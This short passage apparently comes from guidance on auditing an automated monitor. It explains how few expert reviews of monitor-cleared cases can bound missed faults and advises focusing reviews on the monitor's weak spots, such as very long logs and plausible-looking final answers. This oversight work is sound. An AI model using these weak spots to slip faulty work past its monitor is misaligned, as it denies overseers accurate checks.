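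A sample of that size provides little information about rare faults. If experts read 60 randomly chosen cases that a monitor has cleared and find no faults, up to about 5% of the cleared cases could still be faulty. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to read about 300 cases and find no faults. So it makes sense to keep a small random sample for the overall estimate and use the remaining reviews on the kinds of cases where the monitor did worst in earlier tests, such as very long logs or work with a plausible final answer.
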